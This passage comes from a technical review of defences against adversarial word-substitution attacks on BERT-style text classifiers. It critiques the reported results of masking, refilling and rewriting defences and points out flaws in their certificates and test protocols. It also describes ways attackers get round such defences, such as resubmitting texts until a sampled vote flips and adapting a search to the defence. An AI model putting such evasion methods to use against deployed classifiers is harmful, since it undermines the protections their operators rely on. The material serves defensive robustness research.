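This approach defines a change differently, allowing the attacker to replace every word in the text, but only with one of its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, and only if that neighbour is close enough. Bouri and colleagues report no certified radius in words. Their headline figure of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", for a CNN on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, is the accuracy under one attack, so it includes texts for which they did not prove robustness.

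It also counts only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the model got about 57% of all texts right under attack. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 67.3%. That figure is probably a share of all texts, because none of the earlier methods scored above its own clean accuracy. If so, the earlier method was better.

### What a certificate covers

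The proof for RanMASK doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the words. The attacker may know the masking rate and all the classifier's weights, and may have tried millions of versions of the text. As long as the number of changed words is within the radius, the masked copies that hide every changed word still vote as before, and there are enough of them to decide the result. A valid certificate therefore covers adaptive attacks, including ones nobody has thought of.

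The random choices must stay secret, since an attacker who knew which positions the copies would keep could put the changes there. The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while the system in use takes only a sample. If 52% of all copies would vote for the correct label and 48% for a single wrong one, a sample of 100 gives the wrong answer about a third of the time, and an attacker can resubmit the text until that happens.

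In practice the defender receives only the altered text, but can calculate a radius for that text. If the radius is 4 and the attacker changed at most four words, the original would have received the same label. The defender can't tell from the certificate how many words the attacker changed. If the attacker changed more words than the radius, the defender also can't tell from the certificate whether the attack succeeded.

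The definition of a change matters as much as the radius. RanMASK counts any misspelling of a word as one change, but its certificate does not cover TextBugger's "f oolish", which turns one word into two. CERT-ED counts this as two edits, a replacement and an insertion. A certificate based on a synonym list does not cover even a single substitute from outside the list.

RanMASK and CERT-ED need no such list, but they have to treat every replacement alike, including "terrible" for "wonderful". A classifier with a certified radius of 1 on "A touching film with wonderful acting" would have to give the same label to "A touching film with terrible acting". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning of a text in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For a short review, a large certified radius would mean that the classifier ignores words that change the opinion.

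## Masking by gradient, and masking then refilling

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduced RSMI, a defence that uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask and also adds random noise inside the network. Other defences mask words and then have a language model fill the gaps with new ones before classification.

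### Noise and gradients in RSMI

Each time the model runs, RSMI adds random noise to the outputs of three or four layers. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation, σ, between 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the model's output over many runs gives a smoothed classifier, G, whose output changes more gradually as the input numbers change.

RSMI then measures how sensitive the loss is to each token. For a token with embedding x_t and a label y, it computes

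g_t = −∇ log G(x)_y

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t. The token's saliency score is the length of this gradient, ‖g_t‖₂, which shows how fast the loss can rise when the embedding moves slightly. In training, y is the correct label. In use the defender doesn't know the correct label, so RSMI takes the model's own prediction. One run forwards and one backwards through the network score every token, whereas WDR needs a separate run for each word.

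During training, RSMI masks the M tokens with the highest scores, adds the gradients to the embeddings to make the text harder, and updates the model on the correct label. Classifying a text takes up to four steps:

1. **Score.** RSMI runs the model once on the full text and computes the saliency scores.
2. **First vote.** It masks the top M tokens and classifies this masked text five times, with fresh noise each time.
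3. **Test.** A binomial test checks whether the winning label has clearly more than half of the votes. If it does, RSMI returns that label.
4. **Second vote.** If not, RSMI makes 50 masked copies, each hiding M tokens drawn at random from a longer list of high-scoring ones, and returns the label with the most votes.

The printed rule accepts the first vote if the p-value is above 0.98. This makes sense if the p-value is the chance of getting that many votes or fewer from coin tosses, which is 100% for five votes out of five and 97% for four, so only a unanimous first vote passes. Under the usual definition, the chance of getting at least that many votes, even five out of five would fail, with a value of 0.03. Moon and colleagues expect attacked texts to split the vote more often, so most of the extra computation should go to those texts.

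Like WDR, the saliency score also picks out ordinary words that carry the meaning. RSMI limits the damage by masking only two to four tokens per text and by training the classifier to classify texts without their most influential words. Clean accuracy with BERT rose from 90.6% to 92.2% on IMDB and fell from 93.9% to 92.7% on AG News. Moon and colleagues did not test short reviews, where masking does the most harm.

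### How much the masks add

Moon and colleagues used re-run attacks, and also tested a version of RSMI that has the same training but masks nothing in use.

| Dataset and attack | Undefended | RSMI, no masks in use | Full RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 5.9 | 34.9 | 56.4 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 0.6 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| IMDB, BAE | 27.3 | 58.4 | 80.2 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
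| AG News, PWWS | 34.0 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |

*Accuracy under attack with BERT, in %.*

On IMDB under TextFooler, noise and training add 29 points, and masking at inference adds another 21.5. The 56.4% is the best of three training runs, but the average was 55.7%, so choosing the best run made little difference. Masking at inference adds much less in some other rows, with gains of under 3 points against TextFooler on AG News and under 2 against PWWS on both datasets.

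Even the 21.5 points may not all come from the masks. The version without them runs as fast as an undefended model, while full RSMI takes 3.5 times as long, so the faster version evidently skips the repeated runs as well. In a further experiment, accuracy under TextFooler was 64% with five runs and no second stage, and 74.1% with both stages. The 74.1% matches the score for RoBERTa on AG News, where the version without masks scored 66.4%. If all three figures are for the same model, the masks improved accuracy only when the second stage was used.

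Moon and colleagues varied both the noise and the number of masks, and the noise had the larger effect. Raising the noise level σ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 24.2%, and going from two masks to four reduced it further to 21.0%. Each change lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

For these tests, they replaced the second vote with an average of the model's scores, because TextFooler needs information that a vote hides. Accuracy on IMDB was 77.2% with the vote and 56.4% with the average. Their experiment with repeated random masking raises the same concern about defences that only confuse the search (see "Attackers who know the defence").

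### A certificate for distances

RSMI also has a certificate, which builds on a known result for classifiers with noise. If noise of size σ goes into the input, the label can't change as long as

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here x and x′ are the original and altered inputs, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most likely labels under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.3, p_a = 90% and p_b = 10%, the radius is 0.38.

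Moon and colleagues extend this to noise in several layers, but their theorem has 1/(2σ) in place of σ/2. With a single layer the two formulas should agree, but the theorem gives a radius of 4.27 in the same example, which is 11 times too large. It would also guarantee more protection with less noise. The error comes from a lemma that rescales the noise in the wrong direction.

Even with a correct formula, the certificate would cover distances between embeddings, whereas RanMASK's covers numbers of changed words. Replacing "wonderful" with "wondrous" moves the input by the distance between the two words' embeddings, which may exceed the certified radius. Moon and colleagues concede this and describe their evidence for robustness as empirical. The theorem also doesn't cover the masking step, even though a substituted word can change which tokens have the largest gradients.

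### Writing new words into the gaps

Moon and colleagues point out a link between masking and refilling. If m is a text with one gap, the probability of label y is

p(y | m) = Σ p(y | m, w) × p(w | m)

where the sum runs over all words w that could fill the gap. An ideal classifier for masked text would compute this average internally. Mask-and-refill methods approximate it by having a language model suggest words and classifying the results. The literature often calls this purification.

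Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the first such defence for text that they know of. It makes ten copies of the incoming text, replaces random words in each with masks, and inserts more masks at random places. BERT fills in all the masks, and the defence averages the classifier's scores for the ten refilled texts to get one answer. The same BERT model fills in the masks and classifies the texts. It is trained to do both and to resist small changes in the embeddings.

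One of their examples is a film review that says oil "can not last forever". TextFooler changed "forever" to "endless", and one of the refilled copies restored it. But the same copy also changed "powerboards", which the attacker had left alone, to "skateboards". This doesn't affect whether the review is positive, but the same kind of mistake could mislead a classifier that sorts texts by topic.

The results below come from re-running the attacks with BERT. A weaker version of TextFooler tries only 12 synonyms per word instead of the usual 50.

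| Dataset | Synonyms per word | Undefended | Text Adversarial Purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDB | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| AG News | 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| AG News | 50 | 19.4 | 34.9 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler, in %.*

Li, Song and Qiu also tested the defence with parts removed, using the weaker attack on 100 IMDB reviews. Without the special training, accuracy was 72% with ten copies and 20% with one, compared with 10% for undefended BERT. The full training raised the ten-copy result to 86%. Refilling a text once probably helps little because the attacker sends hundreds of queries, each with new random gaps, and needs only one of them to flip the label. Averaging over several copies makes a flip less likely.

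### RMLM's second BERT

*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts the text and then repairs it with a separate BERT model. It first selects 25% of the tokens. Half of these become random synonyms from WordNet, 20% become [MASK], and the rest become [UNK], become random tokens or stay the same, so only about one token in twenty is masked. The separate BERT is trained to recover original texts from ones corrupted this way, and it samples each word from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one.

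RMLM samples two repaired versions of the text. If the classifier gives them different labels, RMLM flags the text as an attack, unless the predictions are too uncertain for the disagreement to mean much. In all other cases, it returns the more confident prediction.

Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 1.8% to 54.7% on IMDB, from 39.0% to 81.0% on AG News and from 21.8% to 52.6% on SST2. Clean accuracy on SST2 fell by about three points, to 87.9%. Some of the gain comes from flagging, which returns no label. Without flagging, accuracy on IMDB was 51.6% under TextFooler but dropped from 32.5% to 17.7% under BERT-ATTACK.

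Training RMLM with synonyms worked better than training it with blanks. When Wang and colleagues retrained it with ordinary masking, accuracy on IMDB fell to 48.5% under TextFooler and from 47.6% to 29.7% under PWWS. They suggest that a model trained only to fill blanks does not learn to correct the attacker's remaining synonyms, which look like ordinary words.

### MaskPure and its three ways of voting

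*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) simplifies the design of Li, Song and Qiu. It makes 11 copies of the text, masks 30% of the tokens in each, and refills them with a BERT model fine-tuned to fill blanks in texts from the same dataset. A classifier with no special training then labels the copies. Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the results, including a vote-share rule and a winner-only rule. If the classifier labels eight of the 11 copies "sports", the vote-share rule gives sports a score of 73%, while the winner-only rule gives it 100%.

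| Combination rule | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, DeepWordBug | IMDB, weaker TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.5 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| Average of the scores | 53.5 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Vote shares | 69.3 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Winner only | 84.0 | 87.8 | 82.0 |

*Accuracy under attack with BERT, in %. The weaker TextFooler tries 12 synonyms per word.*

The last two rules always give the same label for the same set of votes. The winner-only rule differs only in giving the attacker less information, so the 15 points it adds on AG News under TextFooler come from hindering the attacker's search, not from better classification.

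That affects the comparison with Text Adversarial Purification, which averages scores. On IMDB, MaskPure's headline result against the weaker attack is 82.0%, compared with 81.5% for Text Adversarial Purification, but MaskPure scores only 73.0% with averaging. On AG News, MaskPure with averaging is ahead by 2 points against the weaker attack and 19 against the standard one. Gietz and Kalita copied the figures for Text Adversarial Purification instead of rerunning it, and they tested only 100 IMDB reviews, so their IMDB results have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points.

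They also extend RanMASK's certificate to refilled texts. The argument requires the language model to fill identical masked copies in the same way. If the same mask hides every changed word, the masked copies of the original and attacked texts are identical and stay identical after refilling, so RanMASK's counting argument still applies.

The published median radii are 1 at masking rates from 10% to 50%, and 2 at 60% and 70%. They apparently contain the same counting error as RanMASK's. The correct radius is 0 at the 30% masking rate used in the attack tests, and at 70% it can't exceed 1 for a 40-word text.

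### Repairing numbers instead of words

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of refilling inside the network. It adds one layer, trained to remove random noise from the classifier's final internal numbers. When classifying a text, the defence makes ten noisy versions of those numbers, cleans each in five steps and averages the results. Only the extra layer runs repeatedly, so this takes much less computation than refilling and classifying ten texts.

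They also tested RSMI and RMLM under the same conditions. With BERT and TextFooler, RMLM scored 45.6% on AG News and 48.8% on IMDB, while RSMI scored 52.6% and 60.0%. Adding the new layer to RSMI raised its scores to 82.7% and 80.9%. RMLM's AG News score is far below the 81.0% in its original paper, but the undefended model also did much worse in this test (10.2% against 39.0%), so the attacks were probably not equally strong.

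In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed attacks and defences based on this kind of noise removal and found only three such defences for text classifiers.

### Rewriting with a large language model

A large language model can rewrite the whole text without any masks. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite attacked texts, then classified the rewrites with BERT. They report 81.3% accuracy on AG News against the standard TextFooler attack.

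However, the prompt for that result contains the correct label and asks for a sentence that the classifier will assign to it. A real defender doesn't know the correct label, and wouldn't need a classifier if they did. Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to match the label, and 52.7% with a plain request to paraphrase that mentions no labels. This was also a fixed-text test, yet the paper compares its results with those of Text Adversarial Purification, which was tested against re-run attacks.

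A rewritten text can get the correct label even if the rewrite doesn't restore the original words or meaning. In the news item that mentions a "hoax battalion leiter", GPT-3.5 kept all three substituted words and reworded other parts of the sentence, and BERT returned to the correct label with 98% confidence. In another item, consumer prices fell because a rise in energy costs had reversed. GPT-3.5's version of the attacked text gives the opposite cause, "a significant increase in energy costs", but the label, business, was still correct.

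*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which isn't given the correct label. It checks the characters, words, structure and meaning of a text in turn, then returns a cleaned version with an explanation. GPT-3.5 is the classifier. A language model writes the attack texts, so the results aren't comparable with those for TextFooler. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 56.0% to 40.9% on SST2 and from 38.7% to 30.1% on IMDB.

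In one IMDB example, a mostly positive review ends with "I hate the movie", and DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "hate" to "love". Guan and colleagues count this as a successful defence, but the text alone doesn't prove that an attacker wrote "hate". If the reviewer had liked the actors but not the film, the change would have reversed their opinion. To make this change, the model had to decide what the review's sentiment should be, which is the classifier's job. The study compares the defence only with undefended GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek-Reasoner would have done better by labelling the texts itself.

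### What each design needs

| Design | Gradients in use | Classifier runs per text | Model that writes new words | What needs training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM with word counts | no | 1 | none | classifier |
| RanMASK | no | 100 to 1,000 | none | classifier |
| RSMI | yes | 6, or 56 after a split vote | none | classifier |
| Text Adversarial Purification | no | 10 | the classifier's own BERT | one model for both jobs |
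| RMLM | no | 2 | a second BERT | both models |
| MaskPure | no | 11 | a second BERT | second BERT only |
| Rewriting with GPT-3.5 | no | 1 | GPT-3.5 | nothing |

RSMI needs the classifier's weights every time it labels a text, so it can't protect a model that the defender can access only through an outside service. MaskPure and rewriting with a large model can protect such a model because they change only the input text. MaskPure must refill and classify each of its 11 copies. Rewriting needs just one call, but to a model many times larger than BERT, which loses much of the speed that makes small classifiers attractive.

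Wang and colleagues also tested a faster version of RMLM that skips corruption, repair and flagging and uses only the classifier trained alongside the second BERT. It runs as fast as an undefended model. On IMDB it kept 33.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 54.7% for the full defence and 1.8% for ordinary BERT. Under BERT-ATTACK it scored 33.8%, slightly more than the full defence's 32.5%.

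## What the reported tests show and how far they can be compared

Yang and colleagues attacked DDM with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, DeepWordBug and TextBugger on four datasets and compared it with 16 published defences. DDM had the highest average accuracy under attack on every dataset.

| Dataset | Undefended BERT | MI4D | RSMI | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 13.0 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| AG News | 21.6 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 83.8 |
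| IMDB | 8.4 | 71.1 | 55.7 | 80.5 |
| MR | 15.2 | 52.6 | 50.4 | 62.5 |

*Accuracy under attack, in %, averaged over four attacks.*

DDM did not score highest in every test. Under BERT-ATTACK on SST2, it came fourth with 70.3%, behind MVP, the prompt-based method from Raman and colleagues, which scored 75.9%. Under DeepWordBug on IMDB, DDM scored 84.2%, while MI4D scored 89.9%.

The results were similar when RoBERTa replaced BERT, with averages of 71.1% on SST2, 83.0% on AG News, 82.2% on IMDB and 63.4% on MR. These were again the highest averages, although RSMI did slightly better under TextFooler on MR (58.1% against 56.1%).

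Yang and colleagues also ran two experiments under harder conditions. The first used SemAttack, a newer attack that searches the model's internal representations for substitutes. It could change at most five tokens per text and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.9 or higher. DDM averaged 61.7% over the four datasets, compared with 54.8% for MI4D. The second used MNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With both sentences open to attack, DDM averaged 64.0% over the four standard attacks, and no rival scored above 56.2% under any of them.

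### Where the rival figures come from

The comparison with MI4D is the most informative because Yang and colleagues reran MI4D themselves. DDM beat it by 17 points on SST2, 14 on AG News and between 9 and 10 on the other two datasets. Most of the other figures come from the papers that introduced each defence. Those papers used different sets of attacks, so many entries are missing, and each average covers only the attacks that have a figure.

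This affects the leads that Yang and colleagues report over the best earlier defence.

| Dataset | Reported lead | Measured against | Lead on that rival's attacks only | Lead over the best rival with all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 7.2 | MVP (three attacks) | 6.5 | 9.0 (InfoBERT) |
| AG News | 2.5 | Rewriting with GPT-3.5 (one attack) | 1.0 | 13.3 (RSMI) |
| IMDB | 1.4 | Text Adversarial Purification (two attacks) | −1.2 | 9.4 (MI4D) |
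| MR | 12.1 | RSMI (four attacks) | 12.1 | 9.9 (MI4D) |

*Leads in percentage points, calculated from the individual scores. InfoBERT is a training method that limits how much noise the model carries over from its input.*

On IMDB, DDM does worse than Text Adversarial Purification against the two attacks both were tested on. On MR, DDM's reported lead over the best rival is measured against RSMI, even though MI4D scored higher. Some rivals' averages cover fewer than four attacks, but this doesn't always favour DDM. Its lead on SST2, AG News and IMDB is larger than reported if we count only rivals with figures for all four attacks.

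Some of the copied figures also come from easier tests. Text Adversarial Purification's scores with BERT, 81.5% on IMDB and 61.5% on AG News, were measured against a weaker version of TextFooler that tries 12 synonyms per word. Yang and colleagues list only 54.3% and 34.2% for the same defence with RoBERTa, and conclude that the defence is sensitive to the choice of model. The number of synonyms is a more likely explanation, because the scores with BERT fall by about as much when the attack tries 50 synonyms per word.

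The GPT-3.5 figure of 81.3% has a different problem, because the prompt contained the correct label. It is also only a point below DDM's score under the same attack, and with 1,000 test texts, chance alone can move a score of around 80% by 2.5 points in either direction.

It is unclear where the RSMI figures in the DDM comparison come from. Moon and colleagues tested RSMI with TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. They left out BERT-ATTACK because it took about 2,000 times as long as TextFooler to alter one news item. The DDM comparison nevertheless gives RSMI scores for BERT-ATTACK, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The two studies also disagree where they overlap. RSMI's accuracy with BERT under TextFooler on AG News is 63.2% in the original study and 71.7% in the DDM comparison.

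InfoBERT's scores vary even more. Under BERT-ATTACK on AG News, it scores 80.7% in the DDM comparison, 56.0% in tests by Hoang and colleagues, and 42.4% in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues mark their results as statistically significant, using a test that compares DDM's five runs with the strongest rival's score. The test treats the rival's score as exact, so it doesn't account for differences in how two laboratories set up an attack. The marks are also hard to interpret because they appear on every DDM result, including the IMDB score under TextFooler, where DDM is five points behind, and the clean accuracy on AG News, which is the same as undefended BERT's.

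### How the rules of an attack change the score

The figures for undefended BERT seem to be copied too. On AG News and IMDB, all 12 figures for its accuracy and the attack success rate under TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger exactly match Li and colleagues' results. The clean accuracies differ (92.8% against 94.5% on AG News), so they probably come from a separate model. DDM and the undefended model may therefore have faced attacks with different settings.

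Li and colleagues wanted a fair comparison of eleven defences, and found that earlier studies had let attackers do very different things. Many attacks had no limit on the share of words they could change, and some changed every word in a sentence. The benchmark set four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a program that compares sentences.
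- The attacker may try at most 50 substitutes for each word.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

Under these limits, an attacker can change up to 13 words of a 44-word news item using up to 2,200 queries, or 20 words of a 208-word review using up to 10,400. Li and colleagues chose the limits on substitutes and changed words by loosening each one until doing so made attacks little more successful.

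Tighter limits on the attacker raise accuracy under attack without any change to the classifier. In the tests in Text Adversarial Purification, for example, undefended BERT was much more accurate when the attacker tried 12 synonyms per word instead of 50.

The benchmark also bars defenders from using the attacker's synonym list, and it requires a defence that classifies many copies of a text to average the scores instead of taking a vote. Both rules lowered the accuracy of SAFER, a defence that replaces words with random synonyms in many copies. Under TextFooler on AG News, SAFER scored 31.8% under the benchmark's rules, 46.6% when it had the attacker's synonyms, and 78.6% when it used voting. Li and colleagues say voting helps because it hinders attacks that rely on scores. RanMASK's scores in the DDM comparison on AG News and IMDB include figures from this benchmark, so they are for averaging.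 Voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 37.9% to 47.9%.

Results can differ even when studies follow the same rules. Hoang and colleagues used the same limits and software library as the benchmark when they tested AdvFooler, a defence that adds random noise inside the model. In their tests, undefended BERT scored 36.8% under TextFooler on AG News, nearly twice the benchmark's 19.1%. The attacks averaged about 317 queries in both studies. Each study tested 1,000 randomly chosen texts, which gives a margin of error of about three points, far too small to account for the difference.

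Other studies of the same model, dataset and attack add to the confusion.

| Defence tested | Undefended BERT | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MaskPure, averaging scores | 16.5 | 53.5 |
| RSMI | 16.8 | 63.2 |
| FreeLB++ | 19.1 | 51.5 |
| DDM | 19.1 | 82.3 |
| Text Adversarial Purification, 50 synonyms | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Text Adversarial Purification, 12 synonyms | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| AdvFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 |
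| RMLM | 39.0 | 81.0 |

*Accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, in %, from the study of each defence. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that adds noise to embeddings, and did best in the 2021 benchmark.*

RMLM's 81.0% is not directly comparable with DDM's 82.3%, because the attack on RMLM was so weak that undefended BERT kept 39.0%. In the DDM comparison, RMLM is nine points ahead of RSMI under this attack, but it scored below RSMI in the DiffuseDef tests, which used the same conditions for both.

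A small detail of an attack can produce gaps this large. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler's similarity check compares each new version of a sentence with the previous one. The attacker changes one word at a time, so every step can pass the check while the sentence drifts far from the original. When they made the check compare each version with the original text, TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT on AG News fell from 85% to 25%.

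With their model's clean accuracy of 94.6%, that means accuracy under attack rose from about 14% to about 71%. An undefended model under the corrected attack therefore does about as well as RSMI in the DDM comparison. There is no evidence that this detail caused the gap between the benchmark and Hoang and colleagues' results, but readers clearly can't tell how strong an attack was from its name alone.

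### Which kind of test DDM faced

Yang and colleagues drew texts at random from each test set and evaluated DDM on 1,000 that "were successfully attacked". Taken literally, this describes a fixed-text test, but other parts of the article support different interpretations.

The counts of substituted tokens seem to support the literal reading. DDM ran with three different suspicion scores, each of which would give an attacker different feedback, so separate attacks on the three versions should change different numbers of words. But in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the total number of substituted tokens is the same for all three versions, apart from rounding. The accuracies listed beside the word-count version are also the headline results, so the headline results probably come from the same texts.

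This evidence is weaker than it looks. In 13 of those 15 cases, the total is within two tokens of a round percentage of all the tokens in the test texts. On IMDB, for example, the totals are 7.0%, 5.0%, 5.5% and 6.9%. Yang and colleagues may have calculated the totals from a single average rate for each attack and dataset, in which case the totals would match whatever the test was. Or they may have run a new attack on DDM with word counts and reused those texts for the other two scores.

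The effect of inserted masks also suggests that the attacked texts were fixed in advance. Placing masks in front of the text raised an ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 10.3% to 42.3%, although the model had never been trained with masks and the masks hid none of the words. An attacker who searched again with the masks in place could probably find other substitutes that worked, because the model would be predictable and would still receive every substituted word.

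Three other observations fit a re-run attack better:

- **Success rates.** On a set of texts that had all fooled another model, DDM would get each one either right or wrong, so its accuracy and the attack success rate should add up to 100%. They add up to between 88% and 96%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of failed attacks, as in a re-run attack on randomly chosen texts, gives the reported accuracy to within about two points in 15 of the 16 cases.
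- **The size of MR.** Its test set has 1,070 texts, and undefended BERT classifies about 917 of them correctly. At the reported success rates, TextFooler would fool the model on about 850 of those and TextBugger on about 635. Neither attack could supply 1,000 successful examples.
- **Retrained models.** Si and colleagues found that BERT models retrained with a new random seed classified about 76% of saved IMDB attacks correctly. The models that Yang and colleagues retrained with masks or refilled words scored only 20% to 32% on IMDB when they did no masking in use. Saved texts from an undefended BERT should have been much easier for them.

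It is unclear from the article whether DDM was tested against attackers who could query the defended system, so its scores may not apply to such attackers.

### Why saved texts favour masking

Masking does well on saved attack texts partly because small random changes undo many attacks. Hauser and colleagues measured this on AG News with a BERT classifier trained on extra texts containing random word substitutions. They saved texts that had fooled the classifier, then masked randomly chosen tokens. Masking 5% of the tokens, about two words in a news item, reversed 63% of the attacks on average. TextFooler's success rate fell by nearly three quarters, from 52.4% to 14.1%.

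Few of those masks can have removed the attacker's words. In their tests, TextFooler changed about 24% of the words on AG News. At that rate, two randomly placed masks would both miss the substituted words in about 58% of the texts.

Masking more words, at 30% of the tokens, did not help. It reversed only half of the attacks, and clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 76.3%. DDM avoids most of this loss, probably because it trains with masks and targets rare words. However, a comparison with light random masking on the same saved texts would show how much its choice of words adds.

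The evidence for Hauser and colleagues' own defence has the same weakness. The defence makes eight copies of a text, replaces 40% of the words in each with random near-synonyms, and adds up the classifier's scores. It reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 3.9%. But the attacker had queried only the classifier, without this extra step, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not attack the whole system.

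Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the same defences both ways. They tried four ways of changing a text before classification:

- replacing a quarter of the words with random synonyms;
- inserting neutral adverbs before verbs;
- letting a language model replace one part of the sentence;
- translating the sentence into another language and back.

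In the fixed-text test, they applied one of these changes to texts that had already fooled BERT. In the re-run attack, they applied it to every trial version the attacker submitted.

| Change before classification | TextFooler: saved texts | TextFooler: re-run | BERT-ATTACK: saved texts | BERT-ATTACK: re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Random synonyms | 59.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 68.5 |
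| Adverbs inserted | 54.9 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 61.0 |
| Language-model replacements | 57.2 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 59.5 |
| Translation and back | 76.6 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

*Accuracy under attack on SST2 with BERT, in %, without extra training on changed texts.*

Wang and colleagues report that a single random change undid more than half of the saved attacks. Broadly in line with this, the changes recovered between 46% and 63% of the accuracy BERT had lost, averaged over four attacks.

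Of the four defences, translation was by far the best on saved texts but the worst when the attack was re-run against it, where it was useless. Wang and colleagues suggest that it failed because the translation model is also a neural network, which the attacker can fool along with the classifier.

The other three defences did better when the attacker had to run its search against them. Their random changes alter the scores from one query to the next, so the attacker has trouble telling which words matter. The better results may therefore have more to do with how the attacker searches than with how robust the classifier is (see "Attackers who know the defence").

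DDM with word counts has no such randomness. It masks the same words each time it receives the same text, so an attacker gets consistent scores. If its results do come from saved texts, the translation example is a reason to doubt that they would hold if the attack were re-run.

Wang and colleagues also built a complete defence that applies random synonyms only when a detector flags a text. When TextFooler was re-run against this defence, it scored 72.3% on SST2, 66.2% on MR and 89.2% on IMDB. These scores are all higher than DDM's, but the DDM comparison doesn't include this defence. Comparing the two on SST2 would mean little, because undefended BERT scored 36.2% in one study and 4.6% in the other. On IMDB, undefended BERT's scores were close, at 12.4% and 10.3%, but the detector had been trained on TextFooler's output, an advantage DDM lacked.

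### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

All these scores are calculated on the assumption that the original label is still correct after the attack. Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge individual substitutions from four attacks. For each attack, workers saw 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 in a short stretch of text with the change highlighted. They rated whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

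| Attack | Average rating in context | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

*A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree".*

BERT-ATTACK and BAE did worst because they take substitutes from a language model, which predicts words that fit the sentence, whether or not they keep its meaning. PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler when workers saw the words alone, but fell further behind when they saw them in context, because its dictionary often supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

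From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks preserve the meaning of the whole text. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If p is the share of valid substitutions and an attack makes i of them, the chance that all are valid is pⁱ. For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so an attack with three substitutions has about a 1.4% chance of being valid. Averaging over the actual numbers of substitutions gave about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so they claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning.

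This estimate is based on workers' ratings of separate substitutions rather than complete attacked texts. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues think makes the estimate too favourable to the attacks, since several doubtful changes in one sentence are likely to look worse together.

Their standard is stricter than the one in the TextFooler study, where judges gave the original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time. Both results can be true, because changing "touching" to "moving" may slightly alter a review's meaning without changing whether it is positive. A classifier should still label such a review correctly, so for testing a classifier, keeping the label matters more than keeping the exact meaning. But a substitution can also reverse the review's opinion, and a defence that returns the original label is then counted as correct even though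 the label no longer fits the text.

To address the quality of attacks, Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model to tell attacked texts from ordinary ones and required every attack to produce texts that this detector would accept. With this requirement, TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT on SST2 fell from 60.9% to 35.9%, and BERT-ATTACK's fell from 87.3% to 11.7%. The detector excludes many of the clumsiest substitutions, but it doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning. On IMDB, TextFooler still succeeded 41.9% of the time.

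## Attackers who know the defence

Defences that withstand standard attacks often fail against an attack designed for them. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Such an attacker usually follows the gradient, the direction of change that raises the classifier's loss fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, but altered images that fool the classifier still existed. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on attacked images, and these classifiers still labelled 47% and 15% of images correctly under attack.

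Random gradients are the closest parallel to random masking. If a defence changes each image at random before classifying it, a single gradient mostly reflects one random draw. The attacker's remedy is to average over many draws. If t is the random change and f is the classifier's score, then

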